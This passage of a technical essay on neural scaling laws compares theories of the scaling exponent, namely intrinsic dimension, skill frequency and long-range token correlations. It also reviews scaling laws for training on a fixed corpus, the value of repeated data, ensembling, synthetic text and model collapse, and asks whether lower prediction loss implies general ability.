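Another way to estimate the dimension is to work backwards from a published exponent. Miñoza, Legara and Monterola (2026), in *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning*, do this with a theory that identifies certain network layers with solutions of an equation from physics. They assume only that the target function has a limited slope, which gives an exponent of at least $2/d$ instead of $4/d$. From $d = 2/\alpha$, they get 26.3 for Kaplan and colleagues' exponent and 5.7 for an exponent of 0.35 from Hoffmann and colleagues. Using $d = 4/\alpha$ gives about 53 and 11. Miñoza and colleagues call their values order-of-magnitude estimates, and the values are lower bounds on the dimension because the 2026 theory gives $\alpha \geq 2/d$.

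They attribute the gap between the two values to Kaplan and colleagues training their large models on too little data. But the two exponents also describe different quantities, the total loss for the first and only the part above the floor $E$ for the second.

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula can approximately separate the two effects. Their models and those of Kaplan and colleagues overlap in size between 70 million and 1.5 billion parameters. With unlimited data, so that no model is undertrained, the predicted loss falls from 2.56 to 2.00 over this range. A straight line fitted to those losses on logarithmic axes, which assumes no floor, has an exponent of 0.081. If every model instead trains on 23 billion tokens, the most that Kaplan and colleagues used, the exponent falls to 0.066.

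Leaving out the floor therefore lowers the exponent from 0.34 to about 0.08, and limited data lowers it by only another 0.015. The comparison is rough, because the two groups used different text and counted parameters differently. The range of model sizes also matters, since starting at 10 million parameters would give an exponent of 0.105 instead of 0.081, but the missing floor still explains most of the gap.

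The table shows how strongly the inferred dimension depends on the assumed floor. Every row uses the same two losses, 2.56 and 2.00.

| Assumed floor | Exponent | Dimension if $\alpha = 4/d$ | Dimension if $\alpha = 2/d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 49 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 0.15 | 27 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 16 | 8 |
| 1.69 | 0.34 | 12 | 6 |
| 1.8 | 0.44 | 9 | 5 |

The theory describes only the reducible loss, so the exponent should come from a fit that includes a floor for the irreducible loss. Sharma and Kaplan fitted straight lines without a floor, which was harmless for their noiseless artificial data, but Kaplan and colleagues also left it out when they estimated the exponent for text. With a floor of 1.69, the theory implies a dimension of about 12 for text, which makes the disagreement with the measurement much worse. A dimension of 90 guarantees only that the exponent is at least 0.044,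 and the fitted exponent is nearly eight times as large. The bound still holds, but it is too loose to predict much about how fast language models improve.

The choice of exponent also changes estimates of how much larger a model must be to improve. Miñoza and colleagues warn that at a dimension of 26.3, halving the approximation error would take about 83 million times as many neurons. The loss depends on the square of this error, so halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many. With an exponent of 0.35, halving the reducible loss takes about seven times the parameters. Most of the drop in effective dimension from 26.3 to 5.7, which they attribute to Chinchilla's training, comes from how the two groups fitted their curves.

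### Other measurements, and a case with no dimension

More recently, Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, measured the intrinsic dimension of final-layer activations in two larger models, Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The activations were recorded at the last token of prompts taken from question sets on mathematics, law, science and programming. Anderson gives the dimension as roughly 20 to 25 in one place and 15 to 25 in the results. It stayed in that range for every subject and both models, which agrees with Sharma and Kaplan's prediction that models of different sizes map the same data onto manifolds of the same dimension.

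These numbers do not contradict the 90 found for GPT-2, because the measurements differ in three ways:

- **Texts.** Each of Anderson's estimates covers prompts from one subject, with similar instructions, while Sharma and Kaplan sampled unrelated texts.
- **Estimator.** Anderson used the ten nearest neighbours instead of two. In Sharma and Kaplan's tests, using more neighbours usually lowered the estimate.
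- **Sample size.** Anderson's sets ranged from 164 programming problems to 7,473 mathematics problems, compared with 10,000 texts for GPT-2.

Principal component analysis of the same activations needed 501 straight directions to capture 95% of the variation in the mathematics prompts. The gap between this count and the estimated intrinsic dimension could arise because the activations lie on a strongly curved surface with few intrinsic dimensions, or because the estimator misses many of the dimensions.

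Anderson's range is close to the 26.3 that Miñoza and colleagues inferred, but the agreement is weak support for either estimate, because the 26.3 depends on leaving out the floor and using a factor of 2. Anderson also did not fit a scaling exponent to the Llama models, so the study cannot test whether dimension determines the exponent.

In some cases there is no dimension to measure. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, trained small networks on modular addition, which works like arithmetic on a clock face. On a 47-hour clock, for example, 40 plus 10 is 3. An exact solution can represent the numbers as points spaced evenly around circles, so that adding one to every number rotates the arrangement onto itself. Mathematicians call such a set of points a group orbit.

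Every point on the orbit has the same surroundings, and its two nearest neighbours are equally far away. The estimator uses the ratio of those two distances, which is therefore exactly 1 everywhere, so no value of $d$ fits. Adding a little noise to the positions produces an estimate, but it grows in inverse proportion to the noise. Adding noise to an ordinary torus gave a stable estimate near 2. For the activations of a trained network, which lie in a 64-dimensional space, the estimator returned 68 dimensions.

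The loss fell exponentially with the width of the network until it reached a floor. This curve fitted better than a power law with a floor for all eight clock sizes. When data were plentiful, changing weight decay, a training setting that penalises large parameters, altered the rate of decline by a factor of 47, while changing the clock size altered it by only 10%. With ReLU units, the loss still fell exponentially, but the rate depended more on the clock size. The rate of improvement on this task therefore depended heavily on the training procedure.

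Text is not a group orbit, so Kam and colleagues have not shown that it lacks a dimension. One check still applies to text, which is that a real dimension should stay about the same when measured at finer and coarser scales. Sharma and Kaplan's estimate for GPT-2's activations changes from 7 to 90, which shows that the activations do not have one dimension at every scale. Kam and colleagues also cite a one-dimensional regression problem with an exponent of 1, where the geometric theory predicts at least 4. But the theory's bound describes how well a network of a given size could fit the data, and training does not always find the best fit.

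### Skills learned in order of frequency

If dimension does not determine the exponent for text, something else must produce the power law. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models learn many separate skills, starting with the ones that reduce the loss most often. Suppose the $k$-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to $1/k^{1+a}$, and each skill lowers the loss by the same amount whenever it is used. Once a model has learned the $n$ most common skills, summing the loss from the remaining skills gives a total proportional to $1/n^a$. Maloney and colleagues' model has the same sum, with patterns in a spectrum in place of skills.

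If each skill takes a similar number of parameters, the exponent for model size is $a$. The exponent for data is different because a model needs several examples of a skill to learn it. A corpus of $D$ tokens contains enough examples of about $D^{1/(1+a)}$ skills, which makes the data exponent $a/(1+a)$. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a model-size exponent of 0.34, which predicts a data exponent of 0.25, and they found 0.28. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since small changes in the fit move both exponents.

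In this account, a model improves until it runs out of skills to learn or the remaining ones are too rare to appear in the corpus. With $a = 0.34$, a skill ten times further down the list is about 22 times rarer, so a model trained on a fixed corpus stops learning new skills at some point, even if the world has many more. Michaud and colleagues found tentative evidence for this in a real language model. They grouped its predictions by how training on each would change the parameters, and treated the groups as skills. The frequencies of these skills roughly followed a power law that fits the measured scaling exponent. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) note in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that other researchers have proved the idea for simplified systems, including artificial memory and logic tasks and one kind of two-layer network.

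In 2024, Ari Brill combined skills with geometry by modeling a dataset using percolation theory, which studies how randomly linked points join into clusters. When the links are sparse, the data form many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and a model learns them like skills. When the links are dense enough, one cluster dominates and the model has to divide it ever more finely, as on a data manifold. Dimension would then matter for some datasets and not for others, and scaling could end either when the model has learned all the clusters or when it reaches the noise within a single large one.

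### How far back a model can look

Cagnetta and colleagues derive the exponent from two properties of the text, with no adjustable parameters. They consider only the case where the amount of data limits performance. They start from the fact that earlier words help predict the next one, but distant words are harder to learn from.

1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.)
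2. In a corpus of $D$ tokens, chance variation in the counts is proportional to $1/\sqrt{D}$. A model can detect a correlation only if it is larger than this, so the greatest useful distance grows as $D^{1/(2\beta)}$.
3. The uncertainty about the next token falls as more of the preceding text becomes usable. After $n$ tokens it is above its final value by an amount proportional to $n^{-\gamma}$.
4. Substituting the useful distance for $n$ gives

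$$L(D) - H_\infty \propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

Here $H_\infty$ is the uncertainty that remains however much earlier text a reader has seen, and it serves as the floor. The argument assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within the useful distance, so that the distance itself limits performance. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and for methods that count word sequences, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with context length. Deep networks can apparently avoid this form of the curse of dimensionality.

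To test the formula, Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style and Llama-style models from scratch on *TinyStories*, a collection of short stories generated by language models, and *WikiText*, a collection of text from Wikipedia articles. The predicted slopes matched the measured ones well, especially for models with longer context windows. Curves for predictions based on different amounts of earlier text also coincided after rescaling by $\gamma$ and $\beta$, as the theory requires.

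This is a much closer match to language models than the dimension theory has achieved, although $\gamma$ is not fully independent of the models. Cagnetta and colleagues could not count every long context directly, so they estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of their best-trained networks. Three architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that $\gamma$ describes the text. But the collections are small by the standards of current training, and the theory covers the effect of adding data, not of enlarging the model.

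The value of $\gamma$ was 0.325 for *TinyStories* and 0.265 for *WikiText*. These values imply that to halve the remaining reducible loss, the useful distance must become about 8 times longer in the stories and 14 times longer in the Wikipedia articles. If a model's context window is shorter than that distance, its loss flattens even though the text contains more to learn. A longer window would restore progress, so this flattening would not show that the data are exhausted.

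### Hilberg's law

The slow decline in uncertainty is a form of Hilberg's law, a hypothesis about language from 1990. It implies that longer texts keep providing new predictable structure. If uncertainty after $n$ tokens is $H_\infty + c\,n^{-\gamma}$, adding it up over a text of $n$ tokens gives approximately

$$nH_\infty + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}\,n^{1-\gamma}.$$

The term $nH_\infty$ is the part that remains unpredictable. The other term determines how much one half of a text reveals about the other half, and it grows without limit when $\gamma$ is less than 1. With the value of $\gamma$ for *WikiText*, doubling the length multiplies this shared information by about 1.66. The shared information per token falls by 17%, so the returns diminish.

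Under Hilberg's law, then, the structure in language is unlimited, whereas Maloney and colleagues' model has only $M$ hidden features. A language model could keep improving as long as it had more text and a longer context window. A fixed corpus would still limit it, because the size of the corpus determines the greatest distance at which correlations can be distinguished from chance.

The law is less certain at the lengths that matter most for this argument, because Cagnetta and colleagues fitted $\gamma$ only to the initial part of the curve, where their estimates had settled. The same decline might continue over whole books, or it might stop once a reader knows the subject, style and plot. If it stopped, the shared information would approach a limit and the power law would no longer hold.

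### Power laws without power-law data

Explanations based on skills, correlations and spectra all derive the scaling power law from a power law already present in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues describe two lines of work that don't require one. Barkeshli and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial sequences such as random walks on graphs, where each step moves from one point to a randomly chosen neighbour. They observed power-law scaling even when the data had no explicit power-law structure.

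A finite graph has a finite number of links to learn, so improvement on such a task must eventually end. A straight line on logarithmic axes is therefore poor evidence that the data has endless structure. It is equally poor evidence for any particular theory of the exponent, since many mechanisms produce the same line.

Yizhou Liu and colleagues (2025) trace the power law to superposition, a way for networks to represent more features than they have dimensions. The network gives each feature its own direction, but the directions overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. In a network of width $m$, the squared overlap between two random directions averages $1/m$, so doubling the width halves the interference. If the number of parameters grows as the square of the width, this gives an exponent of 1/2. If depth also grows in proportion to width, the exponent is 1/3, close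 to Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34.

If superposition explains the exponent for model size, the limit comes from the network's width. Improvement would end once the network was wide enough to keep its features from interfering with each other, and collecting different data would not remove that interference. A flattening curve would therefore not support the premise that fixed data cause the slowdown.

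### What remains of the dimensionality argument

The dimensionality argument fails when it uses the dimension of language to predict how much larger models must be to improve. There is no agreed dimension to use, and even a reliable one would only give a lower bound on the exponent. With 90 dimensions, the bound allows each halving of the reducible loss to require up to 5.9 million times as many parameters, whereas the fitted exponent of 0.34 implies about eight times as many. The fitted exponent is a better basis for the prediction, although it depends on the estimate of the irreducible loss.

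High dimension is still an obstacle for learning methods that cannot exploit the structure of their data. It is also an obstacle for problems that no model can learn in parts, which may include Samadi and Schuppert's intensive care problem. The success of deep networks on text is evidence that language can be learned in parts.

The more modest claim that fixed data limits the gains from larger models also survives, and it does not require a data manifold. If models learn skills in order of frequency, a finite corpus contains too few examples of the rarest ones. If the useful distance limits performance, the weakest long-range correlations cannot be detected in a finite corpus. In both cases, a larger model cannot recover the missing information, so the reducible loss stops falling before it reaches zero. When this happens depends on how much text is available and how much a model can learn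 from repeated passes over it.

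## What more compute buys when the dataset is fixed

A developer who has run out of new text can still use more compute by training a larger model or by making more passes, called epochs, over the same text. If a corpus has $U$ unique tokens and training lasts $R$ epochs, the model processes $D = RU$ tokens, so ten epochs on 200 million tokens take as much compute as one epoch on two billion. The ten-epoch model is usually worse, because a model learns less from a repeated token than from a new one. Too many epochs also cause overfitting, so the loss on new text starts to rise.

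### How fast repeated text loses its value

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. The first few repetitions of the data were almost as useful as new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

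To describe longer training, they replaced $D$ in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with $D'$, the number of new tokens that would be worth as much as the repeated ones. They assumed that each further epoch is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) writes this as a geometric series. If each epoch loses a fraction $\delta$ of its value, the total is

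$$U\left[1 + (1-\delta) + (1-\delta)^2 + \ldots\right],$$

which approaches $U/\delta$ however long training lasts. Muennighoff and colleagues use a smooth approximation to this sum:

$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/R^*}\right).$$

The constant $R^*$ determines how slowly repeated data loses its value, and it was about 15 in their runs. As $R$ grows, the exponential term vanishes and $D'$ approaches $U(1 + R^*)$, or about 16 times the number of unique tokens.

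| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2U$ | $1.97U$ |
| 4 | $4U$ | $3.7U$ |
| 8 | $8U$ | $6.6U$ |
| 16 | $16U$ | $10.5U$ |
| 64 | $64U$ | $15.8U$ |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | $16U$ |

Under this law, unlimited training on 100 billion tokens cannot beat a single epoch on 1.6 trillion. The penalty for having too little text also shrinks slowly as data grows. With the exponent of 0.353 for C4, sixteen times the data lowers the penalty to about 38% of its value after one epoch on the 100 billion tokens, so endless repetition removes less than two thirds of it.

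The law doesn't account for overfitting, because $D'$ can only rise. Muennighoff and colleagues knew it underestimated the loss of failed runs, such as those trained for 44 epochs. They expected that suitable regularisation, meaning any technique that reduces how much a model memorises its training data, could prevent this.

### Unlimited compute on 200 million tokens

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how far regularisation could lower the loss with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text.

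The first experiments used the standard recipe, with a weight decay of 0.1. A model with 300 million parameters improved with more epochs for a while, and then its loss rose. Adding parameters helped little. Even with the best number of epochs for each size, a roughly tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss with this recipe was 3.75.

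They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together for each size. The best weight decay rose from 0.8 for 150 million parameters to 3.2 for the two largest models, about 30 times the usual setting. Loss now fell with every increase in size, and the four sizes they trained fitted

$$L(N) = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

with $N$ in billions. By this formula a model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of the limit, so even a model a thousand times larger would gain almost nothing. This is saturation in the strict sense, with the corpus held fixed. The exponent is three times Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34, which means that the model gets close to its plateau quickly, as in Bahri and colleagues' variance-limited regime.

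Kim and colleagues got the loss below 3.43 with the same 200 million tokens by ensembling, which means training several models from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. As more such models were added, the loss approached 3.34. One explanation, from Allen-Zhu and Li, is that many features can account for the same data. A single model tends to learn only some of them, while independently trained models learn different ones, so their average uses more of what the data contain.

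Compared with the best settings for a single model, ensembles did better when their members trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay. These settings made each member overfit more but lowered the ensemble's limit to 3.27. The estimated limit was 3.17 when both the number of models and their size grew without bound.

| Recipe | Estimated best loss | Data the standard recipe would need to match it |
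|---|---|---|
| Standard, with tuned size and epochs | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited models | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

Much of this gain does not depend on extrapolation. The best single model they trained was worth 2.09 times the data, and an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models was worth 3.75 times. The 3.17 figure is less certain because it comes from a curve fitted to four limits, each extrapolated from ensembles of at most five models.

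Kim and colleagues repeated the work with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. All three recipes improved with data at about the same rate (exponents of 0.23 to 0.24) and towards similar floors (1.89 to 1.96). If that pattern holds, using the better recipe is equivalent to having about five times the data at any scale. This is a long extrapolation, because Chinchilla's training set was nearly a thousand times larger than the largest one here.

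The models with lower losses also gave better answers. On three sets of simple science and common-sense questions, which Kim and colleagues had not used for tuning, the best ensemble beat the best standard model by 9%. They also report a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency on mathematics. An ensemble of eight models that continued training on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6%, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion averaged 39.2%. That comparison overstates the benefit of ensembling, because the run on the full data kept the original settings. Just reducing the batch size, the amount of text processed before each update, had raised a single model's score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

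### Formulas in which repetition can do harm

Several groups have since proposed scaling laws for fixed corpora, and they disagree about how the limit depends on the size of the model.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens as if they were new and add a separate penalty for overfitting. Their simplest version is

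$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(RU)^{\beta}} + P\,(R-1)\,\frac{N}{U}.$$

Each extra epoch shrinks the third term and enlarges the last one, so every model size has a best number of epochs. The penalty is larger for big models and small corpora. For a 250-million-parameter model and a 200-million-token corpus, the fitted constants give a minimum loss of 3.27 at about 8 epochs. With ten times the weight decay, $P$ is about 70% smaller, and the minimum loss falls to 3.18 at about 16 epochs.

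Lovelace and colleagues also disagree with Muennighoff and colleagues' advice to spend extra compute by adding epochs faster than parameters. Under the new law, beyond a certain point, it is better to train a larger model for fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the conflict to constants that the earlier paper had borrowed from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. When they refitted those constants to Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs, the old law also favoured larger models. They then trained the models that each law favoured, using equal compute and 500 million tokens. The new law's choice, 2.2 billion parameters for 3 epochs, had a perplexity of 17.7 (equivalent to 17.7 equally likely next tokens), compared with 19.3 for the old law's choice, 950 million parameters for 7 epochs.

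Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, start from a different weakness. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula the loss becomes infinite as the data shrink to nothing, whereas a model that has learned nothing can simply guess. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, uniform guessing gives a loss of $\ln 50{,}257$, or 10.82. They call this uninformed baseline $L_0$ and keep the loss between it and $E$:

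$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\frac{h}{1+h}, \qquad h = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{T^{\beta}} + c\,\frac{N^{\gamma}}{U^{\delta}}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of examples processed, counting repeats. The three parts of $h$ are the loss added when a model is too small, trained too little, or too large for its data. Unlimited training removes the second part. As $N$ grows, the first part falls and the third rises, and setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives a best model size proportional to $U^{\delta/(\alpha+\gamma)}$. At that size the loss is still above $E$, but it falls towards $E$ as the corpus grows. With 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size was about 250,000 parameters.

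The formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests on runs held out from the fit. But once Kim and colleagues had tuned weight decay for each model, they found no size beyond which performance got worse, at least up to 1.4 billion parameters. Bryant and Liu say that their constants hold only for a fixed training recipe, so the best size depends on the recipe as well as the data.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, keep the idea of effective data but let the ceiling vary. Unlimited training brings the loss down to

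$$E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{[U(1+R^*)]^{\beta}}, \qquad R^* = K\left(\frac{U}{N}\right)^{-0.42} N^{-0.41}.$$

Model size almost cancels in the expression for $R^*$, so the ceiling on what a repeated corpus is worth depends mainly on the corpus's size. With repetition, a corpus of one billion tokens could be worth at most about 12 times its size, and one of 12 billion about 5 times. Extrapolated to Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the same constants give about 1.6 times. If this were right, repetition would offer commercial developers very little.

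More direct measurements raise doubts about that extrapolation. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition by comparison with matching models trained on new text, instead of inferring it from a fitted formula. A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. With one billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. But when they increased the corpus in proportion to the model, the best number on web text stayed near 4 for models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

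Qin and colleagues' formula has the opposite pattern. Its ceiling hardly changes with model size on a fixed corpus, but falls about fivefold over that range when model and corpus grow together. The two results are not strictly comparable, because a ceiling on effective data differs from a best number of epochs, and Chai and Xiong used no weight decay. Chai and Xiong also point out that inferring effective data from a fitted formula magnifies small errors. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths in the loss changes the estimate considerably. It is therefore still unclear how the ceiling changes at commercial scale.

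Chai and Xiong also found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text. A law based on effective data alone cannot reproduce this. The loss also depended on the order of repetition, not just the number of epochs. Repeating each block of text several times in a row, instead of cycling through the whole corpus, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Computer code, which is more predictable than prose, tolerated fewer epochs.

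In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how a small corpus affects models of different sizes. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts that the difference in loss between a smaller and a larger corpus is the same for every model. Xu, Wu and colleagues found that this difference grew with model size, so a shortage of text hurts large models more. Their five-parameter law, SoftQ, treats model size and data as a joint bottleneck, and it fitted these runs better than a formula with separate terms for each.

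| Study | Scale tested | Best loss on a fixed corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelace and colleagues | 15 million to 1 billion parameters, 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens | Reached after a finite number of epochs, then rises |
| Bryant and Liu | Four small experiments on images, physics and stories, plus five published sets of language-model runs | Reached at a finite model size, above $E$ |
| Qin and colleagues | 14 million to 600 million parameters, 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens | Levels off, with a lower multiple for larger corpora |
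| Xu and colleagues | 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, 100 million to 400 million unique tokens | Depends jointly on model size and corpus size |

### The limit of a recipe and the limit of a corpus

Every limit so far applies to a particular training recipe used on a particular corpus. The limit of the corpus itself would be the lowest loss that any method could reach using that text alone. Nobody has measured this limit, and the loss reached by each new recipe is only an upper bound on it.

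More compute can stop helping on a fixed dataset because of the training settings, even when the data are not exhausted. Lovelace and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same 250 million tokens with different weight decay. At the usual setting, doubling the compute slightly worsened perplexity (the effective number of equally likely next tokens), from 22.9 to 23.1. With stronger weight decay, the same doubling improved it from 21.7 to 20.3.

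Refitting the exponential law also shows that the ceiling of 16 depends on more than the text. On Lovelace and colleagues' runs, $R^*$ was 7.75 with ordinary weight decay and 13.97 with the stronger setting, so the ceiling rose from about 9 to 15 times the unique tokens. On the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues published, including those with up to 64 epochs, it was about 25.

A poorly trained baseline can also make a different kind of model look better than it is. Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one, and they had seemed to get more from scarce data than ordinary models do. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with 100 million tokens, where the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. The diffusion figure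 is an upper bound, so the ordinary model may not be better. Most of the apparent advantage had come from regularising the ordinary model badly. Filling in hidden tokens still helped as an extra training task for an ordinary model, about as much as having 1.3 times the data.

Data still matter a great deal. Kim and colleagues' best estimated loss for 200 million tokens, 3.17, is more than 1.2 above the floor of about 1.9 that their curves approach with unlimited text. Halving that gap would take 18 to 20 times as much text, based on their data exponents. Better training has lowered the plateau considerably, but no known recipe comes close to replacing the missing data. A corpus does limit a model, as the fixed-data premise holds, but the plateau of one recipe is a weak estimate of that limit.

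### How much text there is

Forecasts of when human text will run out have already changed once. In an early estimate cited by Muennighoff and colleagues, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that high-quality English text would be exhausted by 2024. In a 2024 revision, they estimated the usable stock of public human text at roughly 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected the largest training sets to match that stock between 2026 and 2032. Their figure already allows for some repetition, so multiplying it by 16 would count the benefit of repetition twice.

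The growth rates make the exact date of a text shortage less important than it seems. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute quadruples. If developers follow Hoffmann and colleagues' rule that data should grow as the square root of compute, they need twice as much text each year. Training on the same text for four epochs, with repeated text nearly as useful as new text, would then postpone a shortage by two years, and reaching the ceiling of 16 would postpone it by four. A recipe that is as effective as having 5.17 times the data would add a little over two years to the delay possible with the standard recipe. Even a tenfold error in the estimated stock of text would change the date by only about three years.

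Data is already scarce for many uses. After filtering, a large web collection contains on the order of 100 million tokens each of Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. Other data can partly fill such gaps. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's English training text with Python code without harming its average score on 19 language tasks. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) gave small models only 4 million tokens on a specialised subject. Mixing general web text into the last stage of training made those tokens as useful as up to 2.06 times as many. These gains come from added data, so they do not raise the limit of the scarce corpus by itself.

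### Whether synthetic text raises the limit

A language model can produce any amount of text, but that text contains no information about the world beyond what the model acquired in training. If a model has learned only from a given corpus, its output cannot raise that corpus's limit, but it can help another model get closer to that limit.

Kim and colleagues tested this with a 300-million-parameter model trained on their 200 million tokens. They mixed text generated by this model with the original corpus and trained a new model of the same size from scratch. The new model was much better than the first, and matched the loss of 3.43 they had estimated for a single model of unlimited size. They suggest that the new model combines what the first model learned with what it learns from its own random initialization, much as an ensemble does. Training on text from an ensemble of eight models lowered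 the loss of a single 300-million-parameter model further, to 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble itself. Both results are below the standard recipe's plateau, but neither beats the 3.17 estimated for the best recipe on the real text alone.

Paraphrasing is a more common method. Qin and colleagues used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to rewrite each document up to 16 times, as questions, tables and other formats. That model was trained on other text, so its paraphrases could have added outside knowledge. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, paraphrasing raised the ceiling more than repetition did for models below about 50 million parameters, but less for models above about 190 million. For a model with 600 million parameters, the fitted ceiling was about 1.7 times the corpus with paraphrases and 5 times with plain repetition. Other researchers have reported that rephrased text makes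 training three to ten times faster, but faster training doesn't necessarily produce a better final model.

Training on generated text can also cause model collapse, in which models that learn from the output of earlier models get worse over successive generations. One cause is that a finite sample of text can miss rare facts. If a fact appears on average once in every million tokens, a sample of a million tokens will miss it about 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample cannot recover it. The next model then learns from text in which the fact is even less likely to appear. This process removes mainly rare patterns, which a fixed corpus already teaches worst.

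Model collapse depends on whether the original text is kept. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that performance deteriorated when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when the output was added to the real text. Kim and colleagues also avoided collapse by keeping all the real tokens in the mixture. But they tested only one generation of synthetic text, so their result does not cover a web that gradually fills with unlabeled output from many models.

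Keeping the human text preserves the information already in the corpus. Raising the limit on what a model can learn requires information from outside the corpus, which could come from a teacher model trained on other data, a program that checks answers, or the results of actions in the world.

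## Why lower prediction error does not guarantee general ability

Even with unlimited text, a developer would have to show that a lower loss makes a model more capable. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, has argued since 2022 that scaling laws measure how well models predict words, which is not the same as comprehension. He repeats the objection in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). A more technical version of the objection starts from the observation that a dataset needs little structure to produce a power law.

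### A power law without intelligence

Covariance measures how much two variables vary together. It is called a second-order statistic because it involves only two variables at a time. The spectrum in Maloney and colleagues' model comes entirely from covariances, and their learner uses random mixtures of features instead of learning useful ones. Its loss still follows a power law.

Suppose someone generates artificial data from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance spectrum as natural data. The data would have no other structure, because averages and covariances determine a Gaussian completely. The best prediction of one variable from the others would be a weighted sum. A model trained on this data could improve along a power law over many orders of magnitude, but it would learn only the weights. The power law therefore cannot explain why language models can write programs or answer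 exam questions.

This argument shows that a power law is not sufficient for intelligence. It does not show that scaling on natural text fails to produce intelligence, because natural text has structure that the artificial data lack, and a model can also lower its loss by learning that structure.

For language, the evidence is against the stronger conclusion some people draw, that scaling laws reflect only covariance. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula, which worked well for small language models, uses both the correlations between pairs of tokens and the rate at which earlier text reduces uncertainty. That rate depends on whole passages, so it can't be determined from pairs of tokens.

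### A circle with a hundred directions

The covariance argument often comes with an explanation of where the spectrum originates, which is that natural data lie on a low-dimensional manifold and this gives their covariance a power-law spectrum. A circle shows that dimension alone cannot do this. It has one dimension, the angle $\theta$, but each point can be recorded with $2K$ numbers:

$$x(\theta) = (a_1\cos\theta,\; a_1\sin\theta,\; a_2\cos 2\theta,\; a_2\sin 2\theta,\; \ldots,\; a_K\cos K\theta,\; a_K\sin K\theta).$$

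If the points lie evenly around the circle, these coordinates are uncorrelated, and each coordinate in the $k$-th pair has variance $a_k^2/2$. These variances are the eigenvalues, or spectrum, of the covariance matrix. If no $a_k$ is zero, all $2K$ eigenvalues are nonzero. Depending on the $a_k$, they can fall as a power law, fall exponentially or stay constant.

With $K = 50$ and every $a_k$ equal to 1, the circle varies equally in 100 directions. A Gaussian cloud that fills 100 dimensions can have the same covariance, so covariance does not determine the dimension either. Under the $4/d$ rule, the scaling exponent would be at least 4 for the circle and at least 0.04 for the cloud.

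Bahri and colleagues' link between dimension and spectrum holds only for sufficiently smooth functions. The recorded curve is not smooth enough, because high multiples of $\theta$ make it bend back and forth rapidly. Anyone who uses the manifold to explain the spectrum of text must therefore show that text is smooth in this sense as well as low-dimensional. The main conclusion does not depend on this explanation, because a power law can arise without intelligence whatever produces the spectrum.

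### What networks learn after covariance

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested when networks rely on low-order statistics (averages and covariances) and when they start to use relations among three or more variables. They edited images of one class to match the averages and covariances of another. They also generated images that had a class's low-order statistics but were otherwise as random as possible. A network that relies only on low-order statistics should assign both kinds of image to the class whose statistics they match.

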